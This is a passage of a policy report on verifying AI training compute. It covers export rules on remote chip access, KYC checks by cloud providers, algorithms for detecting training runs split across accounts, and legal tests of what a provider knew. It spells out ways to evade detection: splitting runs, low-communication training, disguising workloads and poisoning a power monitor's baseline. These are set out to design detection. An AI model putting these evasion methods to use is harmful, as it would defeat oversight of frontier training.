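- keep the internet addresses from which it logged in;
- store these records for seven years; and
- be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risk of their use. He did not cite the cluster clause as his reason, but SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, has no similar clause.

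| Scheme | Customers | Size that triggers it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Any customer of a US provider | Total FLOP at about the level of GPT-4 | Research proposal |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers | Any size for identity checks; provisionally 10²⁶ FLOP for training reports | Apparently never final |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Any customer | Enough compute for a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Vetoed |
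| Remote access rule, 2026 | Companies tied to China and other listed countries | About 758 H100s | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The last row has the lowest chip threshold and the narrowest set of customers. Anyone borrowing from it for an agreement on training needs to know how it works.

### What the remote access rule requires

US export controls already prevented companies based in China from buying the most advanced American chips, but not from renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Department of Commerce agency that runs export controls, had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips in other countries that they could not have imported into China. National Law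 Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of the biggest importers of AI chips while demand in China collapsed.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while the agency collects comments. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the centre gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

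The duty falls first on whoever sells or ships the chips. It can also fall on the data centre's operator, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer, even if the chips never leave the building. An operator that bought its machines lawfully and later took on a large Chinese customer would need a licence, even if it had no part in importing the machines. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. Operators that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence.

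National Law Review points out that the new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A shell company could therefore rent chips in Virginia for a developer in Shanghai without triggering it.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. By National Law Review's calculation, so do 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's racks of 72 linked B200s.

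TPP measures the capacity a customer has at one time, while a training agreement would probably count total FLOP. A customer near the threshold, with 757 H100s at 40% utilisation, can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, not far short of what DeepSeek-V3 took, and about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. A rule for training runs would need to limit total FLOP as well, as Egan and Heim proposed, or a customer could do a very large run over a long period without ever exceeding the TPP threshold.

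BIS counts capacity at one data centre or across linked data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. Counting linked sites together stops an operator from keeping each site just below the threshold while the customer uses them as one machine. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on whether an operator must add together the compute it gives to separate restricted customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest.

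A subsidiary in Singapore with a parent company in Beijing counts as Chinese. BIS also expects suppliers to find out whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. National Law Review reports that this is meant to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The requirement is broader than the bank test, because the clause the lawyers quote sets no minimum stake such as 25%. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the requirement as extending the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control.

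The rule also covers access through intermediaries. It applies to a data centre if a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a company from a listed one, takes part in that training, or supplies such a company with models. This comes close to checking who receives the weights, which an ownership check misses. It is also very broad. An American or European developer that sells a Chinese company access to its models could meet the last condition, and the licence would then depend on what its customers do.

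To show that it lacked knowledge, a chip supplier now has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers (KYC) and be able to produce it. National Law Review (2026) describes this as a duty to obtain and maintain records. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier whose shipment needs no licence must tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need one.

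BIS treats a data centre's refusal or inability to supply enough information as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes the supplier knows that the use is restricted. Ordinarily a company can benefit from not asking questions, because it can then claim ignorance. Under this clause, a supplier without an answer is worse off than one with a clear answer, which makes the clause the most useful one for a future rule on training.

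Law firms are already turning the rule into procedures for data centres. Katten recommends that providers screen customers and their beneficial owners, make customers declare whether they will train models, and keep a running total of the compute each customer group uses. It also recommends contracts that ban resale and restricted use and let the provider audit customers and cut them off. A checker can ask a provider for evidence of each measure, and a firm that rents out thousands of chips but has none of them would need to explain why.

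One exclusion gives customers a reason to misstate their purpose. Compute used only for a commercial recommender system, which picks products or videos for users, doesn't need a licence if the supplier reports the customer's name and the amount of compute. Training a language model doesn't qualify, but it needs the same chips. The cluster readings described earlier would help expose a false claim.

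The rule creates no general duty to declare training. An American developer can train a model of any size in a European data centre without telling BIS. A licence permits a Chinese company to use the chips, and the new control counts compute for running finished models the same way as compute for training. BIS (2026) describes the purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing export restrictions through data centres in third countries. A provider must find out the nationality of the customer behind the account. A training agreement would need that information only to establish which state should have declared the run.

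The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale questions whether Congress has given BIS power over a service rather than the export of goods, and notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. The bill has had some bipartisan support but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A court could still uphold the rule, since BIS has framed it as a control on the chips and their transfer.

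### Three rentals and what the provider could know

Press reports of Chinese companies using American chips abroad often sound alike but describe quite different failures. Three cases show why a checker should establish early whether the provider knew the customer's name.

Reuters reported in August 2024, based on public tender documents, that Shenzhen University had spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The university had gone through an intermediary, a Chinese company called Yunda Technology. Amazon said that it complied with US law, and the rules then in force did not generally stop Chinese customers from renting such chips. It is unclear whether Amazon knew that the university was the real user. A KYC check could easily have stopped at the intermediary, but a search of public tenders would have turned up the university's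 name.

The amount was also small. At the October 2026 index price, $28,000 buys about 10,000 H100-hours, enough for roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a sixtieth of the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Amazon's prices in 2024 were probably higher, so the money would have bought even less. The case is good evidence that intermediaries can stand between a provider and its user, but not that anyone trained a frontier model that way.

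INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was a known customer. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 in all, for a data centre in Jakarta, and that INF Tech was lined up to use them. The seller was Aivres, a server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur, which is under US trade restrictions. The newspaper described the arrangement as apparently lawful at the time, and INF Tech said that it did no military research. An identity check would have confirmed the customer within an afternoon, but the deal went ahead because the rules allowed it, or most companies believed they did. BIS now maintains that an earlier rule already applied when a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user.

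Based on National Law Review's figures for the racks, the Jakarta cluster has a TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the new threshold. At 40% utilisation it could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is in the range of GPT-4's training compute. This does not show that INF Tech carried out such a run. Under the remote access rule, Indosat would now need a licence to provide the service. Its supplier would also need one to ship the chips, because BIS now requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely.

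Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is itself under suspicion. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating it. Nvidia said it had found no sign that the chips had been diverted. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), from The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet relaying TechCrunch, reports that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of restricted companies. No public finding appears to establish that the company broke the law.

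If allegations like these were true of any provider, its KYC files would be close to worthless, because the firm with something to hide would have filled them in. The checker would have to begin with the provider's own owners and source of money, and then use outside evidence: the chip maker's shipping records, a count of the machines in the building, and the electricity bill. The rule's requirement that sellers examine data centres helps a little, although a seller with billions of dollars at stake has an interest in the result. Governments that host the machines can do more. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. By contrast, when a customer has deceived an honest provider, the provider usually has plenty of evidence and a reason to cooperate.

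### Objections from privacy and sovereignty

Customers who worry about their trade secrets may object to identity checks too. Egan and Heim compare this tension between privacy and security with the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI over access to a locked phone. They answer that a KYC check does not require the customer's code or data, and that a company's bank already has its owners' details.

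That answers the worry about trade secrets better than the worry about harm to individuals. A provider following Egan and Heim's list would hold the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of its customers' owners, all valuable to a thief. The list of possible warning signs also includes directors with links to research institutions in a "country of concern". A crude use of this sign would put ordinary scientists under suspicion because of where they studied or worked. A provider could treat such links as a reason to ask another question, but never as grounds for refusal. It could also delete identity documents once it had verified them and recorded the result. Neither measure would weaken the checks much.

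The remote access rule also creates a commercial problem. A data centre may have to tell its chip supplier how it screens customers, and perhaps who some of them are, even though the supplier may also sell to the data centre's competitors. BIS could let an independent auditor or a government office hold the details and confirm to the supplier that the screening was adequate. FinCEN's November proposal is a partial model because it would let banks collect ownership information from third parties if the customer certifies it.

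Foreign governments have a stronger complaint. An Indonesian company that rents machines in Jakarta to a Chinese customer may break no Indonesian law, yet it now needs permission from Washington. BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls. China's ministries objected to the rule within days. The clause on missing information could be especially awkward, because BIS treats a data centre that is *unable* to answer the same as one that refuses. If local privacy law forbids an operator to hand over its customers' details, it could lose its supply of chips by obeying that law.

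The United States replies that the chips contain American technology and that buyers who dislike the conditions can buy something else. That is a reasonable argument for export controls, which one country can impose alone for as long as others need its products. But it would be a poor basis for an agreement on training runs, because China would be asked to join and an American rule aimed at Chinese customers could hardly serve as the common standard.

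Banking offers another approach. Egan and Heim describe how the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989, sets common standards, which each country puts into its own law. A separate group helps 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. For compute, a national authority could hold the KYC files of the providers on its territory and answer specific questions from inspectors, such as who ultimately controls an account. The checks would have to apply to every customer above the threshold, so that an American developer renting in Malaysia got the same questions as a Chinese one.

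## Add up workloads split across accounts and providers

Any reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone with cash to hide may split it into several smaller deposits. Investigators call this structuring, and it is a crime in the United States even when the money comes from a legal source. Banks must add up the deposits a person makes in a day, including any they know others are making on that person's behalf.

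Compute structuring applies the same idea to a training run. A developer orders several small jobs instead of one big one, or disguises the job, so that no single order reaches the size at which the provider has to check or report it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud providers to catch this and describes three forms of it. With sequential jobs, the developer trains for a while on one account, saves the half-trained model and continues on another account, perhaps at another provider. With parallel jobs, several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and pool their corrections. With disguised jobs, the developer alters the training to resemble other work, such as answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. Sequential jobs are the closest to split deposits, and probably the cheapest option,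 because the training itself hardly changes.

The proposal relies on billing records and cluster readings, which providers mostly keep already. It assumes that providers know who their customers are and can report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. If the checks force a hidden run to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as success, because the model would be out of date when finished.

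### How the two algorithms work

The first algorithm labels jobs. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts that label. Otherwise the provider checks the job's total compute, its speed in FLOP per second, and the bandwidth between its machines against thresholds. A job that reaches all three thresholds is labeled "training", one that reaches only one or two is labeled "potentially training", and one that reaches none is labeled "non-training". If the law requires developers to declare runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total compute at 10²⁴, so that a piece of a split run is still labeled at least "potentially training". They accept that providers will inspect some legitimate jobs in order to avoid missing an undeclared run.

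The second algorithm adds up one customer's jobs over every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest, including jobs booked but not yet started. Within each period, the provider adds the compute of suspicious jobs that ran one after another, and divides the total by the time they took to get their combined speed. It adds jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. It then repeats the sum for combinations of sequential and simultaneous jobs. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or any combined speed reaches a speed limit, the provider refers the customer for inspection.

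The speed limit matters most. The provider sets it so low that a customer who stays below it would need three or four years to reach the legal threshold. The data threshold is harder to choose. Seferis and Fist would estimate how much data a frontier run normally exchanges by multiplying the model's size by the number of updates, then set the threshold a few orders of magnitude lower for safety.

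### Two ways of splitting the reference run

Suppose a rule is meant to stop anyone from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP undeclared within three years. Three years is about 95 million seconds, so the speed limit is about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,060 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need seven and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the limit has a good margin.

The reference run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 145,000 H100s for 100 days. If the developer split it into sequential jobs that stayed below the speed limit, it would take 37 years, however many accounts they used and even if nobody noticed that the accounts were related. To finish sooner, the developer has to run jobs in parallel, and those jobs have to exchange data.

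The table shows two parallel splits. It counts compute at peak speed, as the algorithms do, and assumes that each account has a fast internal network.

| | 20 accounts at one provider | 190 accounts across ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| H100s per account | 7,250 | about 760 |
| Speed per account | 6.9 times the limit | 0.7 times the limit |
| Compute per account in 100 days | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
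| Label for each job | Training | Potentially training |
| Result if nobody links the accounts | Inspection, because of speed | No inspection |
| Result if a provider links two accounts and sees them exchange enough data | Inspection, because of speed | Inspection, because of speed |

A rule based only on total compute would miss the run if it were split across 20 accounts, because each account stays below 10²⁶ FLOP. The speed check catches each account separately, so the provider doesn't need to know that the 20 customers are really one. The provider can apply the check to the order, before the job starts.

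With 190 accounts, each provider has 19, and each account is about the size at which the remote access rule starts to apply. The provider labels every job as potential training because the job uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP and runs on a fast network. But the second algorithm clears each customer because neither the customer's total nor its speed is high enough. Linking any two accounts would change the result, since together they have about 1,520 H100s. So the outcome depends on whether the provider finds out that two of its customers are working on the same thing.

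### Where the argument is weakest

Seferis and Fist reason from how training works and report no experiment. Their argument about sequential jobs is sound because it is little more than arithmetic. Their argument about parallel jobs depends on several conditions that a checker can't take for granted.

The biggest problem is identifying which accounts belong to the same customer. The second algorithm collects jobs by customer ID, so it depends on the KYC check having already linked the shell accounts. If a developer has a separate, convincing shell company for each of 190 accounts, the algorithm runs 190 times and clears 190 customers. Banks have the same problem when the real owner of the money has friends make the deposits.

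A provider can reduce the problem by grouping accounts that exchange a lot of data, whatever names are on them, and applying the speed limit to the group. This works best when the accounts are at the same provider. When they are at different providers, each one sees only a large, steady flow to an outside address, which could be a backup.

Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That may be right for an entire run, but far more firms can supply the few hundred connected chips needed for a piece of a split run. A system that collects records from the ten largest clouds would miss pieces placed with smaller ones.

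The method also gets worse as the legal threshold falls. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would give a speed limit of about 11 H100s, which would put practically every business customer under suspicion. Even a limit of 1,060 H100s produces many flags. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, enough for nearly 15,000 clusters of that size. The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for a suspicious label equals about 278,000 H100-hours at peak speed, which cost about $760,000 at the October 2026 index price. The largest tenants, who rent hundreds of thousands of chips, would exceed the speed limit every day of the year, so a flag would add no information about them.

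The sums also omit compute that the customer never bought. If a developer downloads a model with public weights and continues training it, the provider's total covers only the additional training. Seferis and Fist acknowledge a related problem, that removing such a model's safety training takes few resources, and treat it as outside their method.

### Training with less communication

Seferis and Fist write that their method fails in one case, parallel training that needs almost no communication. When they wrote, low-communication methods had trained models of up to about a billion parameters, on four servers with eight chips each. By 2026 the largest such run reported complete was Covenant-72B. More than 70 participants on ordinary internet connections trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B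 Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed*. That works out to roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or a thousandth of the reference run.

The basic method is to let each group of chips train alone for a while before it shares its corrections. Epoch AI reports that groups can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 updates, each group in conventional parallel training with full-precision numbers would send about 630 petabytes over the run. Dividing by 500 still leaves about 1.3 petabytes, or over a gigabit per second continuously for 100 days, which is far more than a cluster sends when it answers questions in text.

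A data threshold of 630 terabytes, three orders of magnitude below conventional traffic, might be too high. This run would exceed it by a factor of two, but Epoch AI describes ways to compress each exchange by a further two to four times, which could bring the traffic below the threshold. A threshold four orders of magnitude below conventional traffic would be safer, but it would also flag more customers who are just moving large datasets.

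Seferis and Fist expected data exchanges at regular intervals to reveal a hidden run. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained with such exchanges. By Epoch AI's account, its participants trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for seven. Newer methods smooth out this pattern. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes training models using on the order of a thousand chips, in separate groups that never wait for each other. Each group sends its copy of the model in pieces, at staggered times, to a central machine that merges them. A provider looking for data passing directly between two accounts would find none, so it should also look for accounts that send similar amounts to the same outside address, after setting aside common storage services.

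Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips this decade. Its doubt is about volunteers and small companies, though, and a developer that can pay $950 million in rent already has access to the chips. Epoch AI also expects large companies to avoid these methods because they can build more efficient data centres, but a ban or a duty to declare would give some of them a reason to accept the inefficiency. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that violators of an agreement might spread a run over many sites of, say, 5,000 chips, and that even fairly small data centres might need monitoring.

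The inefficiency could be large. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 190 groups would need 2.8 times the compute, and the rent would rise from $950 million to about $2.6 billion. This is a crude extrapolation from small experiments. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model over the internet reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. That penalty would be much smaller, but the figure comes from a developer describing its own product.

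### Telling training from other work

The algorithms only pick out customers for inspection, and somebody then has to decide whether a flagged job was training. Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can't stop a job from being flagged, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the compute that training needs. This is right about total compute and speed but less convincing about bandwidth, which low-communication methods do reduce. A customer can also use a good disguise to offer an innocent explanation after a job is flagged.

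Several experiments in 2026 tested whether measurements can detect disguised training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, using readings the chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. They used these recordings to build a classifier that distinguishes training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of other work for training.

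Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the software in response. Against the hardest disguises, designed by someone who knew how the software worked, it caught 43% to 87% of jobs when the type of disguise was new to it. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips together, which is encouraging because a frontier run has to use many. However, their largest machines had only eight chips. They also assume the customer cannot tamper with the readings, which is not a safe assumption on a bare-metal machine.

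A sensor on the power cable avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised workloads. Software could use these recordings to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen. It recognised training largely by the brief weight update at the end of each step.

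Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates into ordinary inference, 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the update itself raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart worried that an opponent might fool such measurements by making training about 20% slower. These results suggest the slowdown would be larger, though a state may be willing to accept it.

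Scher and Thiergart suggested a way to make disguise harder. An inspector reviews the code once to confirm that the job is what the operator says it is, records its power draw, and afterwards only checks that the power draw still matches. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. The software learned only what the declared work looked like, so it needed no examples of training or of disguises. It flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training and caught all 188 episodes in which Kimpson slipped training into declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

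The monitor is vulnerable to tampering with the original recording. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, and the software then missed every sample of one of the hidden training jobs, while raising no extra alarms on the declared work. An operator who secretly trains for a minute and a half during the inspector's visit could therefore disable the monitor unnoticed. The inspector needs access to the code at least once to be sure what the chip is running during the recording.

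Metering the electricity supply of a whole data centre takes less hardware than putting a sensor on every chip, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests that approach. In a big training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange data together, about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls with each cycle. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that takes two readings a second. The best disguise escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but in a small-scale test it needed 93% more compute to train a model equally well. That much extra compute would raise the rent for the reference run from $950 million to about $1.8 billion.

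No one has confirmed these results in a real data centre yet, and the simulated pattern for inference is the researchers' guess. The method is also weaker against split runs than against whole ones. It detects a periodic pattern, which other work can also produce, and can't determine how big the run is. A provider with 19 hidden accounts probably also has customers who are openly training smaller models, and their patterns would show up on the same meter.

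For customers who want chips only for inference, the provider could skip classification and use Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips with capped bandwidth. A group of 128 H100s would take over 300 years to complete the reference run. But some honest inference, particularly with images and video, needs more bandwidth than the cap would allow. The provider would also have to account for low-communication training when setting the cap.

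### Shared records and compute accounting

In the example with 190 accounts, no provider can catch the run on its own unless it links two of the accounts, so somebody has to combine the records. Each account does about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed, so if providers reported every job above 10²⁴ FLOP to a central body, it would have records of all 190.

Seferis and Fist suggest that providers protect customers' privacy by reporting an identifier instead of a legal name. The central body would have to issue these identifiers, based on the beneficial owner that each provider's KYC check finds, so that an owner has the same identifier at every provider. To catch owners that the checks missed, each report should also include the number and type of chips, the start and end dates, the source of payment, and the volume and destination of outgoing data. One match would be weak evidence, but it would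 be hard to explain as coincidence if ten providers each had nineteen new customers, each using about 760 chips for the same 100 days and sending similar amounts of data to the same place.

Seferis and Fist think adding up workloads across providers is technically easy but politically hard, because the United States, the EU and China would need a common procedure. They suggest that providers could start exchanging records voluntarily. But competitors might hesitate to show each other their customer lists, so a government office would be a more natural recipient.

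All of this assumes that the provider is honest, since the algorithms run on its own records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting, a method that doesn't depend on the provider's honesty. The provider declares everything its chips did. The checker estimates the total compute independently, for example with its own power meters, and tests whether the declared jobs add up to it. The checker also re-runs a sample of the jobs, as in Scher and Thiergart's scheme, on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

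This would put the 190 accounts in a difficult position, because each would have to declare what its chips were doing. If an account claimed to be answering users' questions, the checker could regenerate some of the answers. If it claimed to be training a small model, the checker could rerun part of the training on the declared data. The results shouldn't match, because the real job was also using corrections from the other accounts. If the operator declared the chips idle, power readings would show that they were running.

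Accounting also has to cover all the providers together. Suppose ten providers each have 100,000 H100s and can each explain 95% of their chip-hours over 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the unexplained 5% at one provider is enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below a threshold of 10²⁶, but the total across all ten is 1.7 × 10²⁶, which exceeds it. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the providers would have to explain about 97% of their combined chip-hours. The reference run would be easier to find because it would occupy 14.5% of the chips.

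Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller customers. A large cloud falls within that scope, but a small firm that rents out a single cluster of 760 chips may not, which leaves the same gap as a register of only the biggest providers. Baker and colleagues list large, scattered collections of chips as a separate problem for a checker to solve. They also expect operators to be able to evade the technical parts of the scheme until researchers make substantial progress on the sensors, the trusted clusters and the tests for falsified code and data. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology, and they suit a split run fairly well because somebody has to open 190 accounts and keep them working together.

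## Decide whether the provider knew

Some of the people who keep a hidden run going may work for the provider. The provider's share of the blame depends on whether those employees knew three things: the customer was training a model above the reporting threshold, the law required someone to declare the run, and nobody had declared it.

Invoices and cluster readings can show that the provider knew about the training, and a company that rents out thousands of chips will struggle to claim it had never heard of a law requiring large runs to be declared. It is harder to prove that the provider knew its customer hadn't declared the run, because the provider's own records don't show that.

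### Four grades

| Grade | What the provider believed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know | It had no good reason to suspect an undeclared run | It made sensible checks, or the customer deceived it |
| Careless | It saw a risk, perhaps a serious one, or should have seen it | It failed to follow up, but took no steps to stay ignorant |
| Wilfully blind | It thought the run was probably undeclared | It deliberately avoided finding out |
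| Took part | It knew the run was undeclared | It supplied the chips anyway, or helped to hide the run |

The careless grade covers what lawyers call negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed) and recklessness (noticing a serious risk and going ahead anyway). A compliance officer who forgets to ask for the declaration is careless, while one who deletes the question from the form because he expects a bad answer is wilfully blind.

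### How American law defines knowledge

The US Export Administration Regulations define knowledge, and that definition already applies to data centres under the remote access rule. BIS counts a person as knowing of a circumstance if they are certain or nearly certain of it, or if they have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". An investigator may infer that awareness if the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

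The definition gives no figure for a "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. That would have covered many careless companies, because investigators could have judged them by what a sensible exporter would have realised. The current text keeps the old wording, so the test is still what the company was actually aware of.

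BIS applied the wider part of its definition of knowledge in July 2025, when it and the Justice Department announced a $140 million resolution with Cadence, which makes chip-design software, over exports to China. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), the BIS settlement rested on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and not only on actual knowledge. The case resembles a shell account because the Justice Department said that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had used an alias to sell to a military university under US trade restrictions. The department quoted an email in which a sales manager told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. An email like that can establish what a provider knew faster than months of power readings can.

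The Supreme Court (2011) set a stricter test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent case about deep fryers. A manufacturer called Pentalpha had copied SEB's fryer and supplied the copies to Sunbeam for sale in the United States. It had copied a model sold abroad, where products don't usually carry American patent markings, and it had not told the lawyer it hired to look for patents that its fryer was a copy. The Court could think of no reason to withhold that fact except to be able to deny knowledge later. It held that a person is wilfully blind if they:

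- believe there is a high probability that a fact exists; and
- take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk as knowledge. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it required neither a high probability nor any effort to stay ignorant.

The two tests can lead to different findings about the same provider. Suppose an account manager thinks a customer has very likely declared nothing, and keeps renting out the chips. On a plain reading of the export definition, the manager already knows. Under *Global-Tech*, the manager is at most reckless until somebody acts to avoid finding out, for instance by telling the compliance team not to ask. The wilfully blind grade in the table follows *Global-Tech*, so a regulator using the export definition could treat some providers in the careless grade as knowing.

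Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not stretch a law that requires knowledge to cover something they think equally bad. He also pointed out that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it isn't true. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal law, allows for this by excluding anyone who actually believes that the fact does not exist. A provider that grew suspicious, asked, and accepted a plausible but forged declaration could rely on that exception.

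A checker should also assess what the provider knew at each date. Morrison Foerster notes that the remote access rule is based on what a company knows at the time of the transaction, and that a change of use counts as a new transaction. A provider can be innocent when it signs a lease in January and wilfully blind by March, while the lease is still running.

### Why knowledge may not be enough

A provider whose staff knew everything may still not be an accomplice under American law. The most recent authority is the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to copy music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but cut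 off only 32 subscribers for copying, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion.

All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider shares liability for a customer's copying only if it intended its service to be used for copying. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged the copying or tailored the service to it so closely that the service had no other significant use. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that customers break the law and does too little to stop them.

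Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result. She thought the ordinary law on aiding and abetting should also apply, but that the music companies could not show that Cox meant to help the copying. She relied on two other recent decisions to explain what such proof would require.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiff blamed social media companies for an ISIS attack because they had hosted the group's propaganda and done too little to remove it. The Court ruled that an accomplice must consciously and culpably take part in a wrongful act to help it succeed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and their services were too remote from the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court accepted that gun makers knew some dealers sold guns illegally, but found that Mexico had not identified specific criminal sales. Sotomayor added that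 a court can infer intent when someone acts knowing that harm is certain or nearly certain, as when they hand a gun to a person they know will shoot.

A cloud provider looks more exposed than Cox or Twitter on several of these points. A prosecutor can identify the specific contract, and the provider may have built a network for that one customer. Waiving the usual checks would count as special treatment. But *Cox* is still a problem for the prosecutor, because a cluster designed for training works equally well for a declared run. The provider would have tailored its service to training, which is lawful, and may have said nothing to encourage the customer to hide the run.

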